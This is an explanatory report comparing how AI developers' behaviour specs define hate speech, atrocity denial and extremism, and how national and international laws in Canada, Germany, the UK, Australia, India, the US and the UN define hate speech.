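# Using outside institutions' definitions in AI behaviour rules: hate speech, denial and extremism across countries

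## What does it mean to base a model's rules on an outside definition?

Companies that build large language models describe how they want a model to behave in a document called a behaviour spec. They use the spec to guide the model's training and to test the finished model. A spec usually includes instructions against hate speech, denying atrocities such as the Holocaust, and helping extremist groups. People disagree about what these terms cover, and countries have written different answers into their criminal laws.

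A developer can write an in-house rule, whose key terms it defines itself, or an anchored rule, whose key terms are defined by a named outside text, list or body. An anchored rule may be as short as "do not write hate speech, as the UN defines it". Legislators also define terms this way. The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026) created an offence of promoting hatred by displaying the symbols of terrorist groups, and it relies on a list the government already keeps to identify those groups.

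### From the page to the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example of a behaviour spec. OpenAI's companion essay, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), calls it "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour the company wants, leaves out the training recipe, and is written mainly for people to read. A developer can apply a spec's definitions in several ways. During training, the developer can reward answers that fit the rule, so that the model learns the behaviour and doesn't need the text later. The developer can also put a definition in the system message, the instructions the model receives before the user's first words, or use a classifier, a separate model that only labels text, to screen requests and answers. Someone can replace a definition in a system message in an afternoon, but training takes longer, and OpenAI concedes that it may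 lag behind the spec. If a developer changes its definition of hate speech in only one place, the model and the classifier may apply different definitions.

OpenAI also considers whether a capable enough model could work out the right behaviour from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". It answers that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values, and that people could not debate where the limits lie if the goal were that vague. This is a good argument for writing down what "hateful" means, but it does not settle who should write the definition.

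### Definition, threshold and consequence

A rule against hate speech needs to specify what the term means (the definition), how severe speech must be before the rule applies (the threshold), and what the model then does (the consequence). An outside source might supply only the definition.

Canadian criminal law separates the definition of hatred from the threshold for an offence and the penalty. Bill C-9 defines hatred as an extreme and intense emotion, and links it to "vilification and detestation". Under section 319(2) of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2004), the threshold is wilfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group through statements made "other than in private conversation". The Parliament of Canada has added that a statement does not meet this threshold solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". The offence carries a prison term of up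 to two years.

Apart from the definition, little of this transfers neatly to a chatbot. "Wilfully" describes a speaker's state of mind. When a user asks a model for a leaflet, the relevant state of mind is presumably the user's, and the model has only a few typed lines from which to judge it. A chat with an assistant is much like a private conversation, so a literal reading could exempt nearly everything a chatbot writes, including text the user later posts in public. Prison has no equivalent in a chatbot's rules, so the developer must decide whether the model refuses, answers with added context, or answers plainly.

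The consequence of crossing a threshold should also influence where it is set. A high bar makes sense for an offence that can put someone in prison, but a refused request does the user much less harm. A developer that copies a criminal threshold, which was meant for prosecutors, may find its model writing material that few people would want from it. A developer can as easily make the opposite mistake by copying a definition written for monitoring or education. Such a definition can be broad because nobody goes to prison for falling under it, so a model that refuses everything it covers will refuse many requests.

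*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) describes software that separates definition from threshold. The software asks a language model ten narrow yes-or-no questions about a text, rather than asking whether the text is hate speech. Each question is put in a separate call, with the question and a short rationale in the system message. The questions include whether the text targets people for a protected characteristic (a trait such as race or religion that a definition covers), whether it contains a slur, and whether the writer endorses the hostile words or merely quotes them. A small decision tree then turns the ten answers into a verdict, and it learns where to draw the line from whichever collection of labelled examples the researchers train it on. The researchers chose not to set one line for every collection because the labellers had worked from different definitions.

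The same researchers compared definitions from the UN, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and platforms including Meta and YouTube. They found that the definitions share a core of hostile content aimed at a protected group, but differ in scope and in where enforcement begins. The comparison uses short extracts, so it probably overstates the agreement. It still suggests that a developer choosing between definitions should look first at the list of protected groups and at the enforcement threshold, if the source has one.

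### Five kinds of outside source

Statutes and court rulings are the most exacting source. A statute binds the people and companies in its jurisdiction, whatever a company's spec contains. Canada's new definition of hatred took effect on July 18, 2026, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026). Courts interpret statutes and sometimes narrow them. According to the Canadian Bar Association's summary of the 2013 *Whatcott* case, the Supreme Court of Canada struck from Saskatchewan's human rights code a ban on speech that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of any person" on a prohibited ground. The rest of the provision stood. A model using the code's old text would have had the wrong definition once the court ruled, so a reference to a statute needs to include the case law.

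A rule based on a legal definition also needs to name the section of the law, because different offences can cover different groups. The new hate crime offence in Canada's Bill C-9 covers hatred based on language, but the list of identifiable groups for section 319(2) of the Criminal Code, as given by the legal magazine LawNow, does not include language.

An official list names groups but does not provide a definition. Canada's "listed entities" are groups that its government has designated under its anti-terrorism law. The designation has legal force in Canada but does not bind other countries. A list appeals to developers because it gives a yes-or-no answer about a named group. It gives no guidance on a group that no government has listed, and a group's absence from the list does not prove that it is harmless.

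Intergovernmental bodies issue working definitions, which are not binding. The UN's working definition of hate speech covers communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" with reference to people on the basis of who they are, and its list of traits ends with "other identity factor". The UN fact sheet *Hate Speech, Mis- and Disinformation* acknowledges, before giving this definition, that no definition is universally accepted.

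Human rights treaties, such as the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, bind the states that ratify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* says the convention identifies hate speech both by its content and by its harmful consequences. An AI company has no direct duties under the convention, but the convention affects it through national law and judges' decisions. For example, the Canadian Bar Association notes that an assessment of whether a hate speech provision is constitutional should take Canada's treaty commitments into account.

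Scholarly or professional consensus is not binding, and its authority depends on evidence. OpenAI uses it in a sample answer about conversion therapy (the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity), which cites "major medical bodies" for the finding that the practice lacks scientific validity. Consensus works well there because the question is factual, as is whether a massacre took place.

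Hate speech is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four possible bases for defining it, taken from the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm the speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the kind of words it uses, and its bearing on dignity. Post thinks the choice between them depends on what the definer wants to achieve. Alexander Brown, another scholar, calls the term "systematically ambiguous" and considers the search for a universal definition futile. A developer that bases its rule on scholarship still has to choose which scholar's definition to use.

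### Writing, describing and classifying

When a user asks for new text, the model has to apply one definition. In two examples from OpenAI, a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn. The model leaves out "no white people" but keeps "no parents", because the spec's list of protected characteristics includes race but not parenthood. American federal housing law protects families with children, although courts have doubted that it applies to choosing a roommate. A rule based on that law might treat the second ad differently.

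When a user asks whether a group is extremist, the model can report who has designated the group and let the user weigh that information. OpenAI does this in a sample answer to someone thinking of joining the jihadist group ISIS. The answer lists the United States, the UN and the European Union among those that have designated it. Such an answer can include several outside definitions and report any disagreement between governments.

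A model may also be asked to classify other people's text, as when a content moderator pastes in two hundred comments and asks which are hate speech. OpenAI permits this even when the model would not be allowed to write the comments itself. The developer has the least reason to use its own definition here. A moderator in Toronto probably wants to know whether the comments break Canadian law or the platform's policy, so a sensible rule would have the model apply whichever the user names, or at least state which one it applied.

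### One rule, written four ways

Suppose a user asks for a comic poem portraying the people in the local refugee hostel as lazy, smelly and always on their phones. The poem is for a village newsletter, and the user wants no slurs and does not call for anyone to leave. The table gives four versions of a rule against hateful content and the likely result of each if the model refuses whatever the rule covers. The scholarly version uses legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's dignity-based account of hate speech.

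| Version | The rule as written | The poem |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Do not insult or demean people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or similar traits. | Probably refuse |
| Statute | Do not wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group, as sections 318 and 319 of Canada's Criminal Code define those terms. | Write it |
| UN definition | Do not write hate speech, as the UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech defines it. | Refuse |
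| Scholarly definition | Do not write text that undermines the basic social standing of a group's members, in Waldron's sense. | Depends on the setting |

The in-house version resembles OpenAI's October 2025 text, whose list of protected groups ends in "etc." The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes for the August 2026 revision are to other parts of the text. The poem is plainly insulting, but it is unclear whether "similar traits" includes being a refugee. Until the developer adds an example, the model could interpret the phrase differently from one day to the next.

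The Canadian statute doesn't cover the poem, because refugees as such are not an identifiable group and ridicule falls well short of detestation. A prosecutor might argue national origin, though, if everyone in the hostel came from one country. But the poem easily meets the UN definition, because its language is pejorative, refugee status is arguably an "other identity factor", and the definition has no test of intent or severity that might exclude a joke.

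Waldron's version is the hardest to apply. He locates the harm of hate speech in people's loss of recognition as social equals, and describes it as "a sort of slow-acting poison" that accumulates. Whether one poem contributes to that harm depends on what else the villagers have been printing and saying, which the model cannot see. Other scholars' definitions would give different results. The poem would be allowed under a definition that covers only slurs, while the philosopher Susan Brison's definition covers group vilification that creates "a hostile or intimidating environment", which also depends on conditions in the village.

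The results change if the poem mocks men instead of refugees. The in-house and UN versions both cover gender, so both block a joke that many people would find harmless. The Canadian list includes sex, but ridicule still does not amount to hatred under that definition. On Waldron's account, the poem hardly threatens men's standing as equals, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether dominant groups can be targets of hate speech. A developer that liked the UN definition but wanted the model to write the joke would have to add its own threshold, and that part of the rule would be in-house.

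The choice of a source also depends on the body behind it. Legitimacy is the standing that gives the people affected by a body's definition reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. A parliament has more legitimacy with its own voters than with other people. Capture happens when an interested party controls a definition, or how it is applied, for its own ends, as when a government puts its peaceful opponents on a terrorism list. Drift happens when an outside definition changes without any decision by the developer that relies on it. For example, Bill C-9 repealed a defence for opinions on religious subjects or texts. A rule that followed section 319 as amended (a dynamic reference) would have changed too, while a rule tied to the text as of an earlier date (a static reference) would have stayed the same.

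## What do developers' published rules do now?

Most published rules for AI models forbid hateful or extremist content without taking a definition from outside the company. When developers mention outside bodies, they usually treat them as a source of general values or of facts for the model to report. Developers have also had little help deciding how to define hateful or extremist content. Leading developers around the world have begun to publish behaviour specs, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on writing them.

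### OpenAI

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and its latest revision on October 29, 2026. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the headings of the two most relevant rules: "Do not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". The October 2025 version keeps both. OpenAI gives examples of protected traits but does not take them from any law, and it names no court, treaty or list for deciding whether an agenda is extremist. Because the extremism rule specifies agendas "that promote violence", a movement that wants to abolish elections peacefully seems to fall outside it, though some governments would call it extremist.

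In the February 2025 version, both rules had the highest level of authority, which OpenAI called "platform" until renaming it "root" that September. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, including businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. A German newspaper could tell the model to apply a stricter definition of hateful content than OpenAI's, but not a looser one.

OpenAI says that root rules come only from its spec and the detailed policies the spec contains. Text that the model quotes or retrieves from a website has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. If OpenAI wanted its extremism rule to follow the UN's sanctions list as the UN amends it, the model could look up the list, but the spec would have to make the list binding. In October 2025 OpenAI let models give some retrieved material implicit authority where this matches the user's intent.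 That exception would not help much here, because a user who wants propaganda does not intend the list to apply.

The spec's red lines, which OpenAI applies to every deployment, include a commitment never to let its models facilitate severe harms such as "crimes against humanity, war crimes, genocide", terrorism and persecution. Treaties define several of these crimes, but the red lines cite no treaties, and the spec's own section of definitions covers technical words such as "token" and "tool". The lack of a definition hardly matters for mass killing, since the model should not help with it under any name. Persecution is harder, because there is no sharp boundary between it and discrimination. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits the term to severe deprivations of fundamental rights, but the spec gives no such test, so the model has to decide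 for itself where discrimination becomes persecution.

OpenAI's extremism rule does not depend on the designations in its sample answer about ISIS. The rule would cover ISIS even if no government had listed it.

Another of OpenAI's root rules, "Comply with applicable laws", gives outside bodies more say because it bars the model from producing illegal content. This works as a dynamic reference to every relevant statute. It is much vaguer than a reference to a named section, because the model has to work out which laws apply and how courts have read them. OpenAI also limits how far it adapts its own products to particular places, but makes an exception for legal compliance.

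OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec seems not to change the rules on hate and extremism. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. It reorganised the spec around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of the changes, which mentions neither hate nor extremism. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged.

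Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. That would be a weakness in rules with undefined terms, because the examples then have to show what the terms mean. OpenAI also added a default that the model should follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Norms are also an outside standard, but no institution publishes them, and people in Lagos and Stockholm would describe them differently.

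### Anthropic

Anthropic once drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, but has since moved away from it. The constitution it published for its Claude models in May 2023 was a list of short principles, several of them based on the Declaration. During training, a model compared two answers and chose the one that better satisfied a principle. Under one principle, the model chose the answer that discriminated less on grounds including language, religion, political opinion and birth, a list that closely follows the Declaration's. Unlike Canada's list of identifiable groups, it includes political opinion.

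The Declaration supplied the traits but no threshold. Anthropic did not have to state how bad an answer must be before the model refuses, because the model only had to choose the less bad of two answers. The same principle would be little use to a moderator who must decide whether a single comment breaks a rule.

Anthropic chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because people from many legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted it, which made it one of the most representative statements of values the company could find. But its drafters could not have foreseen in 1948 problems such as online impersonation, so Anthropic took other principles from sources including Apple's terms of service. The company acknowledged that the selection reflected its own choices.

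Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long essay about Claude's character and judgement. It does not define hate speech or extremism, and critics have objected that it does not use the term "human rights". Anthropic says it uses ethical words such as "good" to mean whatever people ordinarily mean by them. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions cover extreme harms, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. It leaves most other requests, including requests for bigoted jokes, to Claude's judgement.

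*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specs, contrasted OpenAI's detailed guidelines with Anthropic's broader principles. Mowshowitz thinks the gap has, if anything, widened since, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising virtue.

### A benchmark, two platforms and a Swiss charter

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, offers definitions that many developers could share. Its AILuminate safety benchmark, released in December 2024, sorts harmful answers into twelve hazard categories. The hate category covers answers that demean or dehumanise people because of sensitive personal characteristics, while terrorism and genocide come under violent crimes. A developer that adopted these categories would anchor its rule to a shared definition and could compare its model with others tested the same way. However, MLCommons is only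 partly an outside body, since its members include Google and Meta.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, bans hate speech and the facilitation of violent extremism without defining either. The company's guidelines for its Gemini app are more specific, ruling out statements that dehumanise people, or advocate discrimination against them, on the basis of a "legally protected characteristic". The guidelines leave the list of groups to the law but do not specify which country's law applies. It is unclear, for instance, whether they cover an attack on Dalits, because India's constitution forbids caste discrimination but American federal civil rights law does not mention caste.

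Meta applies its Community Standards to AI-generated posts as well as human-written ones. Its January 2025 hateful conduct policy uses Meta's own definition, which covers direct attacks on people based on listed characteristics, including caste and serious disease. For extremism, its dangerous organisations policy combines Meta's own criteria with US lists of groups the government has designated as terrorist. This is the clearest use of an outside list among these companies' rules. However, the policy governs what appears on Meta's platforms, and people also use Meta's models elsewhere.

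Apertus is a language model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers wrote a charter based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and multilingualism. The charter calls for respectful communication and the prevention of harm but does not define hate speech. The developers did not use the domestic definition available in Swiss criminal law's provision on discrimination and incitement to hatred.

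| Developer | Term | Definition used | Outside source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hateful content | Hateful content aimed at protected groups, with an open-ended list of traits | None | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Extremism | "Extremist agendas that promote violence", with no further definition | None for the rule; a sample answer cites US, UN and EU designations | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Genocide | None; named as an example of severe harm | None | October 2025 |
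| Anthropic | Discrimination | The less discriminatory of two answers, judged on listed traits | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | May 2023 |
| Anthropic | Hate speech, extremism | None; ethical words keep their ordinary meaning | None | January 2026 |
| MLCommons | Hate | Demeaning or dehumanising people for sensitive personal characteristics | None in the short definition | December 2024 |
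| Google | Hate speech, violent extremism | None | None | December 2024 |
| Google (Gemini app) | Discrimination | Dehumanising people, or advocating discrimination, over a "legally protected characteristic" | The law, with no country named | Undated |
| Meta | Hateful conduct | Direct attacks on people over listed characteristics | None | January 2025 |
| Meta | Dangerous organisations | Meta's own criteria, plus listed groups | US terrorist designations | In force in 2025 |
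| Apertus | Respect, harm | General principles | Swiss constitutional values | September 2025 |

### Denial

OpenAI's spec, Anthropic's two constitutions, Google's prohibited use policy and the Apertus charter do not define atrocity denial, and AILuminate's short definition of hate does not mention it. Meta bans Holocaust denial by name as a form of hateful conduct, but it gives no general definition of denial that a moderator could apply to Rwanda or Srebrenica.

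OpenAI's rules on honesty do not clearly fill this gap, even though denial is false, because a user can override the truthfulness default with an explicit instruction. If a user asks whether the Rwandan genocide happened, the model should answer that it did. But a request for a persuasive leaflet arguing that it did not is an explicit request for a different factual stance, so the default no longer clearly stops the model. For the rules to prohibit the leaflet, it would have to break another one. It might count as hateful content directed at Tutsi people, but it is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether denial is hateful in itself. A leaflet that acknowledges the killings but calls them an ordinary civil war would be even harder to classify.

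### Why developers write the rules themselves

OpenAI says that publishing detailed rules helps people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended, and gives its research, legal and policy staff a shared vocabulary. It also says that detailed rules make the model more predictable. A model rarely has full information about a user's situation or how its text will be used, so many answers involve judgement calls. Specific rules settle many of these in advance, so that similar prompts get similar answers.

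OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that people should be able to understand and discuss the choices involved in shaping a model's behaviour. It later gathered the views of about 1,000 people in a pilot described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The public's role is advisory. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from several parts of the company approves the final text.

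An anchored rule could serve most of these purposes. A statute is public, people already argue about it, and courts have applied it to awkward cases. OpenAI compares the spec to a written constitution, which needs case law for situations its drafters did not foresee. A developer that adopts a legal definition also gets its existing case law.

OpenAI also sets a demanding test for a good rule. One reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. OpenAI's rule on hateful content does poorly on this test in the case of the comic poem about refugees. A definition with a closed list of groups would at least settle whether refugees are protected.

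The best argument for in-house rules is that developers can revise them quickly. OpenAI wants to revise its spec as it learns from use, and it usually aims to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead. Parliaments and treaty bodies rarely work that fast. If users found a new way to disguise racist propaganda, OpenAI could add an example to its spec within weeks.

OpenAI also worries that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore keeps its unbreakable rules few and leaves the rest to users and developers. This reasoning counts against making a definition as broad as the UN's one of the unbreakable rules. It also counts against in-house definitions, because a company that decides which statements are hateful is adjudicating morality too, though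 on a smaller scale.

Anthropic makes a different kind of argument in its 2026 constitution. It accepts that rules are more predictable than judgement, make violations easier to spot and are harder for users to manipulate. But it expects rigid rules to produce bad results in situations nobody anticipated, so it mostly keeps them for cases where a mistake would be extremely harmful. This argument counts against any fixed definition of hate speech, whether a company or a court wrote it. Without one, a user who thinks Claude was wrong to refuse a satirical sketch has no definition to cite.

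## How do definitions of hate speech differ between countries?

Most countries restrict some speech that attacks people for their race or religion. Their laws differ in which groups they protect, what kind of statement counts, and what a prosecutor must prove about the speaker. The United States has no general legal category of hate speech.

The easiest way to compare the definitions is to break each one into elements: the protected characteristics, the type of expression, the speaker's intent, whether the speech is public, how likely harm must be, and the defences. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) similarly identifies 14 elements across 20 definitions. Almost all the definitions include a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link to a characteristic of the target's group. Many criminal laws also require the speech to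 be public, but this is not among the 14 elements, possibly because most of the 20 definitions came from research papers.

Breaking a definition into elements also helps people without legal training apply it. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) found that laypeople could label posts consistently under European Union law once the researchers split the legal judgement into simpler decisions, such as whether a post targets a protected group.

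### The international texts

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty, requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The article does not mention sex, disability or sexual orientation. The treaty doesn't define hatred, but the Camden Principles, which the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 published in 2009, define hatred and hostility as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation".

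In 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which explains how states should apply Article 20. The plan appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), and proposes that courts consider six things before treating speech as a crime:

- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- the speaker's intent (recklessness is not enough)
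- the content and form of the speech
- its extent, including the size of the audience
- the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might follow

Under the Rabat Plan of Action, speech can be a crime even if nobody acts on it, but a court should find a reasonable probability that it would have led to action against the group. The same sentence could therefore be criminal when a minister broadcasts it during a riot but lawful when a teenager posts it to four followers. The plan is not binding, but the UN's expert on freedom of expression, quoted by the Carter Center, urged states to adopt its interpretation.

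Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) (ICERD) protects fewer kinds of group but covers more speech. It does not list religion, but it requires states to make it a crime to spread "ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", with no test of intent or likely harm. States must also act with "due regard" to other rights, including freedom of expression, though how much this softens the duty is disputed. The United Nations counts 182 parties to the convention, including the United States, which ratified it with a reservation protecting its own free speech law.

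The broad working definition that covered the comic poem about refugees comes from the UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, launched in 2019. UN guidance from 2020 sorts speech that meets this definition into three levels of severity. States must prohibit speech at the top level, which is incitement to genocide, or to discrimination, hostility or violence under Article 20(2). They may restrict speech at the middle level, such as some threats and harassment, if the restriction is clear in law, necessary and proportionate. They should leave speech at the bottom level legal, even if it is offensive, and respond in other ways, such as education.

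The UN's definition of hate speech therefore includes a lot of speech that the UN thinks nobody should be punished for. A developer that writes "as the UN defines it" adopts all three levels, probably without meaning to. If it wants only the top level, it has to say so in the rule.

### Europe

The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires every member state to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or one of its members, because of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. States may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting. The decision explains "hatred" only as hatred based on these characteristics, so it gives courts and AI models no measure of how intense the hatred must be. It sets a minimum for national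 laws, and a developer that wants a usable threshold has to look to those laws.

Germany's main hate speech provision is section 130(1) of its Criminal Code. In the translation in the University of Nottingham's *Incitement*, it applies to speech made "in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace". The first part covers inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or "segments of the population", or calling for "violent or arbitrary measures" against them. The second covers insults and defamation that attack a group's human dignity. German courts apply this second part only to speech that denies that the group's members are equals in the community, so an ordinary insult is not enough.

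The German list is open-ended because it includes "segments of the population". Courts have applied this term to asylum seekers, and in 2020 an appeal court in Cologne applied it to women. The comic poem would therefore target a protected group in Germany, though not in Canada. But calling people lazy and smelly would probably not count as an attack on their dignity.

German politicians want to change section 130 further. In August 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, proposed making denial of Israel's right to exist an offence under the section, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). A separate government bill on the penalty would bar people sentenced to a year or more under section 130 from standing for office, according to Rath's *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (2026). The fact-checking page Faktenfackel's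 *Link* adds that courts could choose whether to impose the ban, which would last two to five years. Only the Bundesrat's proposal would change what a model with a rule based on section 130 should refuse.

In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 sets different thresholds for different groups. For race, a speaker commits an offence by using threatening, abusive or insulting words that are intended or likely to stir up hatred. For religion and sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. The Act also expressly protects criticism, ridicule and insult of religions. An insulting leaflet might therefore be a crime if it is about an ethnic group but lawful if it is about a religious one. Scotland's own Act, in force since April 2024, also covers characteristics such as age and disability, so "hate speech under UK law" has no single definition.

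### Canada

Canada's definition of hatred comes from a 1990 case about James Keegstra, an Alberta schoolteacher who taught his pupils that Jews were treacherous and had invented the Holocaust. The Supreme Court upheld the offence of wilfully promoting hatred by four votes to three, partly because it interpreted hatred as an extreme emotion. It also held that speakers promote hatred "wilfully" if they intend to, or if they know that their speech is practically certain to do so. The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026), better known as Bill C-9, copies the core of the court's interpretation of hatred into the Criminal Code. Department of Justice Canada says that courts were already applying that interpretation.

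In *Whatcott*, the Supreme Court gave "hatred" a similar meaning in Saskatchewan's human rights code, which is a civil law. William Whatcott had delivered flyers attacking gay people to homes in the province. Under the civil test, a flyer breaks the code if a reasonable person aware of the context would think it likely to expose the group to hatred, whatever the speaker intended. The court found that two of the four flyers it considered broke the code.

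The Combatting Hate Act's symbols offence covers the Nazi Hakenkreuz, the SS bolts, the noose and terrorist groups' symbols. It has a defence for legitimate purposes such as journalism, education and art. A developer could include a similar exception in its own rule, since people often ask models for help with history lessons and novels.

The repeal of the defence for religious opinions caused more argument. Colsy (2026), in *Canada passes hate crime bill after repeal of religious texts defence*, reports faith leaders' warnings that Christians could face prosecution for citing scripture on sexual morality. The Act says that religious statements on matters of public interest remain lawful if the speaker does not wilfully promote hatred. This adds little, since the offence already requires wilful promotion of hatred. The old defence may not have added much either, because it applied only to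 opinions expressed in good faith, and the Supreme Court observed in *Keegstra* that good faith seems to rule out the intent the offence requires.

### Australia

After the antisemitic terrorist attack at Bondi Beach on December 14, 2025, the Australian government drafted a law that would have made it a crime to promote or incite racial hatred (Parliamentary Library, *Bills Digest No. 34, 2025-26*, 2026). Parliament passed the law on January 20, 2026 without this offence. In its explainer, *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Act 2026*, the Executive Council of Australian Jewry supports the Act overall but regrets the removal.

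According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Act 2026*, the law raises the penalties for advocating or threatening violence against protected groups and lets the government list hate groups. The protected characteristics include religion, disability, sexual orientation and political opinion. Despite its title, the Act does not include the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism or any other.

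Australia's older civil law, section 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, protects fewer groups but covers more speech. It is limited to race, colour, and national or ethnic origin, and a public act can break it by being reasonably likely to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate". Judges have said that the effects must be serious, and the Act exempts art, research and fair comment made in good faith. Several states also have their own criminal laws against inciting hatred. A developer that asks for "the Australian definition" could therefore get this rule on insults or one about violence against a longer list of groups.

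### India and the United States

India's national criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (in force since July 2024), has no single definition of hate speech. The closest offence is section 196, which covers promoting disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill-will between groups on grounds that include religion, race, language, caste and "any other ground whatsoever". Section 299 punishes deliberate and malicious insults to a religion or religious beliefs. Indian courts have narrowed the older versions of these offences by requiring proof of intent, but "ill-will" is still a much lower threshold than Canada's "detestation".

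American law, by contrast, has no general exception to free speech for hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Other exceptions, such as the one for true threats, also apply whether or not the speech is hateful. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the court confirmed that speech does not lose constitutional protection because it demeans people for their race or religion. American hate crime laws increase the penalties for crimes such as assault when the attacker chose the victim because of a protected characteristic, but they do not ban hateful opinions.

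### The elements side by side

| Source | Protected characteristics | Expression | Intent | Publicity | Likelihood of harm | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR Article 20(2), with Rabat | Nationality, race, religion | Advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence | Required | One factor of six | Reasonable probability | None listed |
| ICERD Article 4 | Race, colour, descent, national or ethnic origin | Racist ideas; incitement to discrimination or violence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Due regard" to other rights |
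| UN Strategy | Open list, including religion, race and gender | Attacks; pejorative or discriminatory language | None | None | None | None |
| EU Framework Decision | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Incitement to violence or hatred | Required | Required | Optional public order test | Left to national law |
| Germany, section 130(1) | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups; "segments of the population" | Incitement to hatred; calls for violent or arbitrary measures; attacks on dignity | Required | Through the public peace test | Capable of disturbing the public peace | None in this subsection |
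| Canada, section 319(2) | Closed list, including race, religion, sex, age and disability | Promotion of hatred | Wilful | Anything except private conversation | None | Truth; reasonable belief on a matter of public interest; exposing hatred to remove it |
| England and Wales, race | Colour, race, nationality, ethnic or national origins | Threatening, abusive or insulting words | Required unless hatred is likely | Not only inside a home | Required unless intended | Limited |
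| England and Wales, religion and sexual orientation | Religion, sexual orientation | Threatening words | Required | Not only inside a home | None | Protection for criticism and, for religion, ridicule |
| India, section 196 | Open list, including religion, language and caste | Promotion of enmity, hatred or ill-will | Required by courts | Not stated | None for promoting enmity | None listed |
| Australia, section 18C (civil) | Race, colour, national or ethnic origin | Offensive, insulting, humiliating or intimidating acts | None | Required | Offence reasonably likely | Art, research, fair comment |
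| United States, *Brandenburg* | None | Incitement to lawless action | Required | None | Imminent and likely | Speech is protected by default |

To see how the elements work together, suppose someone posts three statements on a town's public forum during a quiet week. Ruritanians are an invented ethnic minority, and the Blue Lamp is an invented religion. The verdicts below are likely readings, and a lawyer could contest several of them. India's verdict on the third statement is based on section 299.

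| Source | "Ruritanians are rude and can't drive." | "Shops here should stop serving Ruritanians." | "The founder of the Blue Lamp was a con man." |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR with Rabat | No: too mild | Probably no: urges discrimination without severe hatred | No: criticism of a religion |
| ICERD | Probably no: no claim of superiority | Yes: incites discrimination | No: religion not covered |
| UN Strategy | Yes: pejorative | Yes: discriminatory | Probably no: not aimed at believers |
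| EU | No: no incitement | Probably no: discrimination not listed | No: no incitement |
| Germany | No: dignity intact | Arguable: may be an "arbitrary measure" | No: not aimed at believers |
| Canada | No: not hatred | Probably no: no detestation | No: not hatred |
| England and Wales | No: hatred unlikely | Probably no: hatred unlikely | No: protected criticism |
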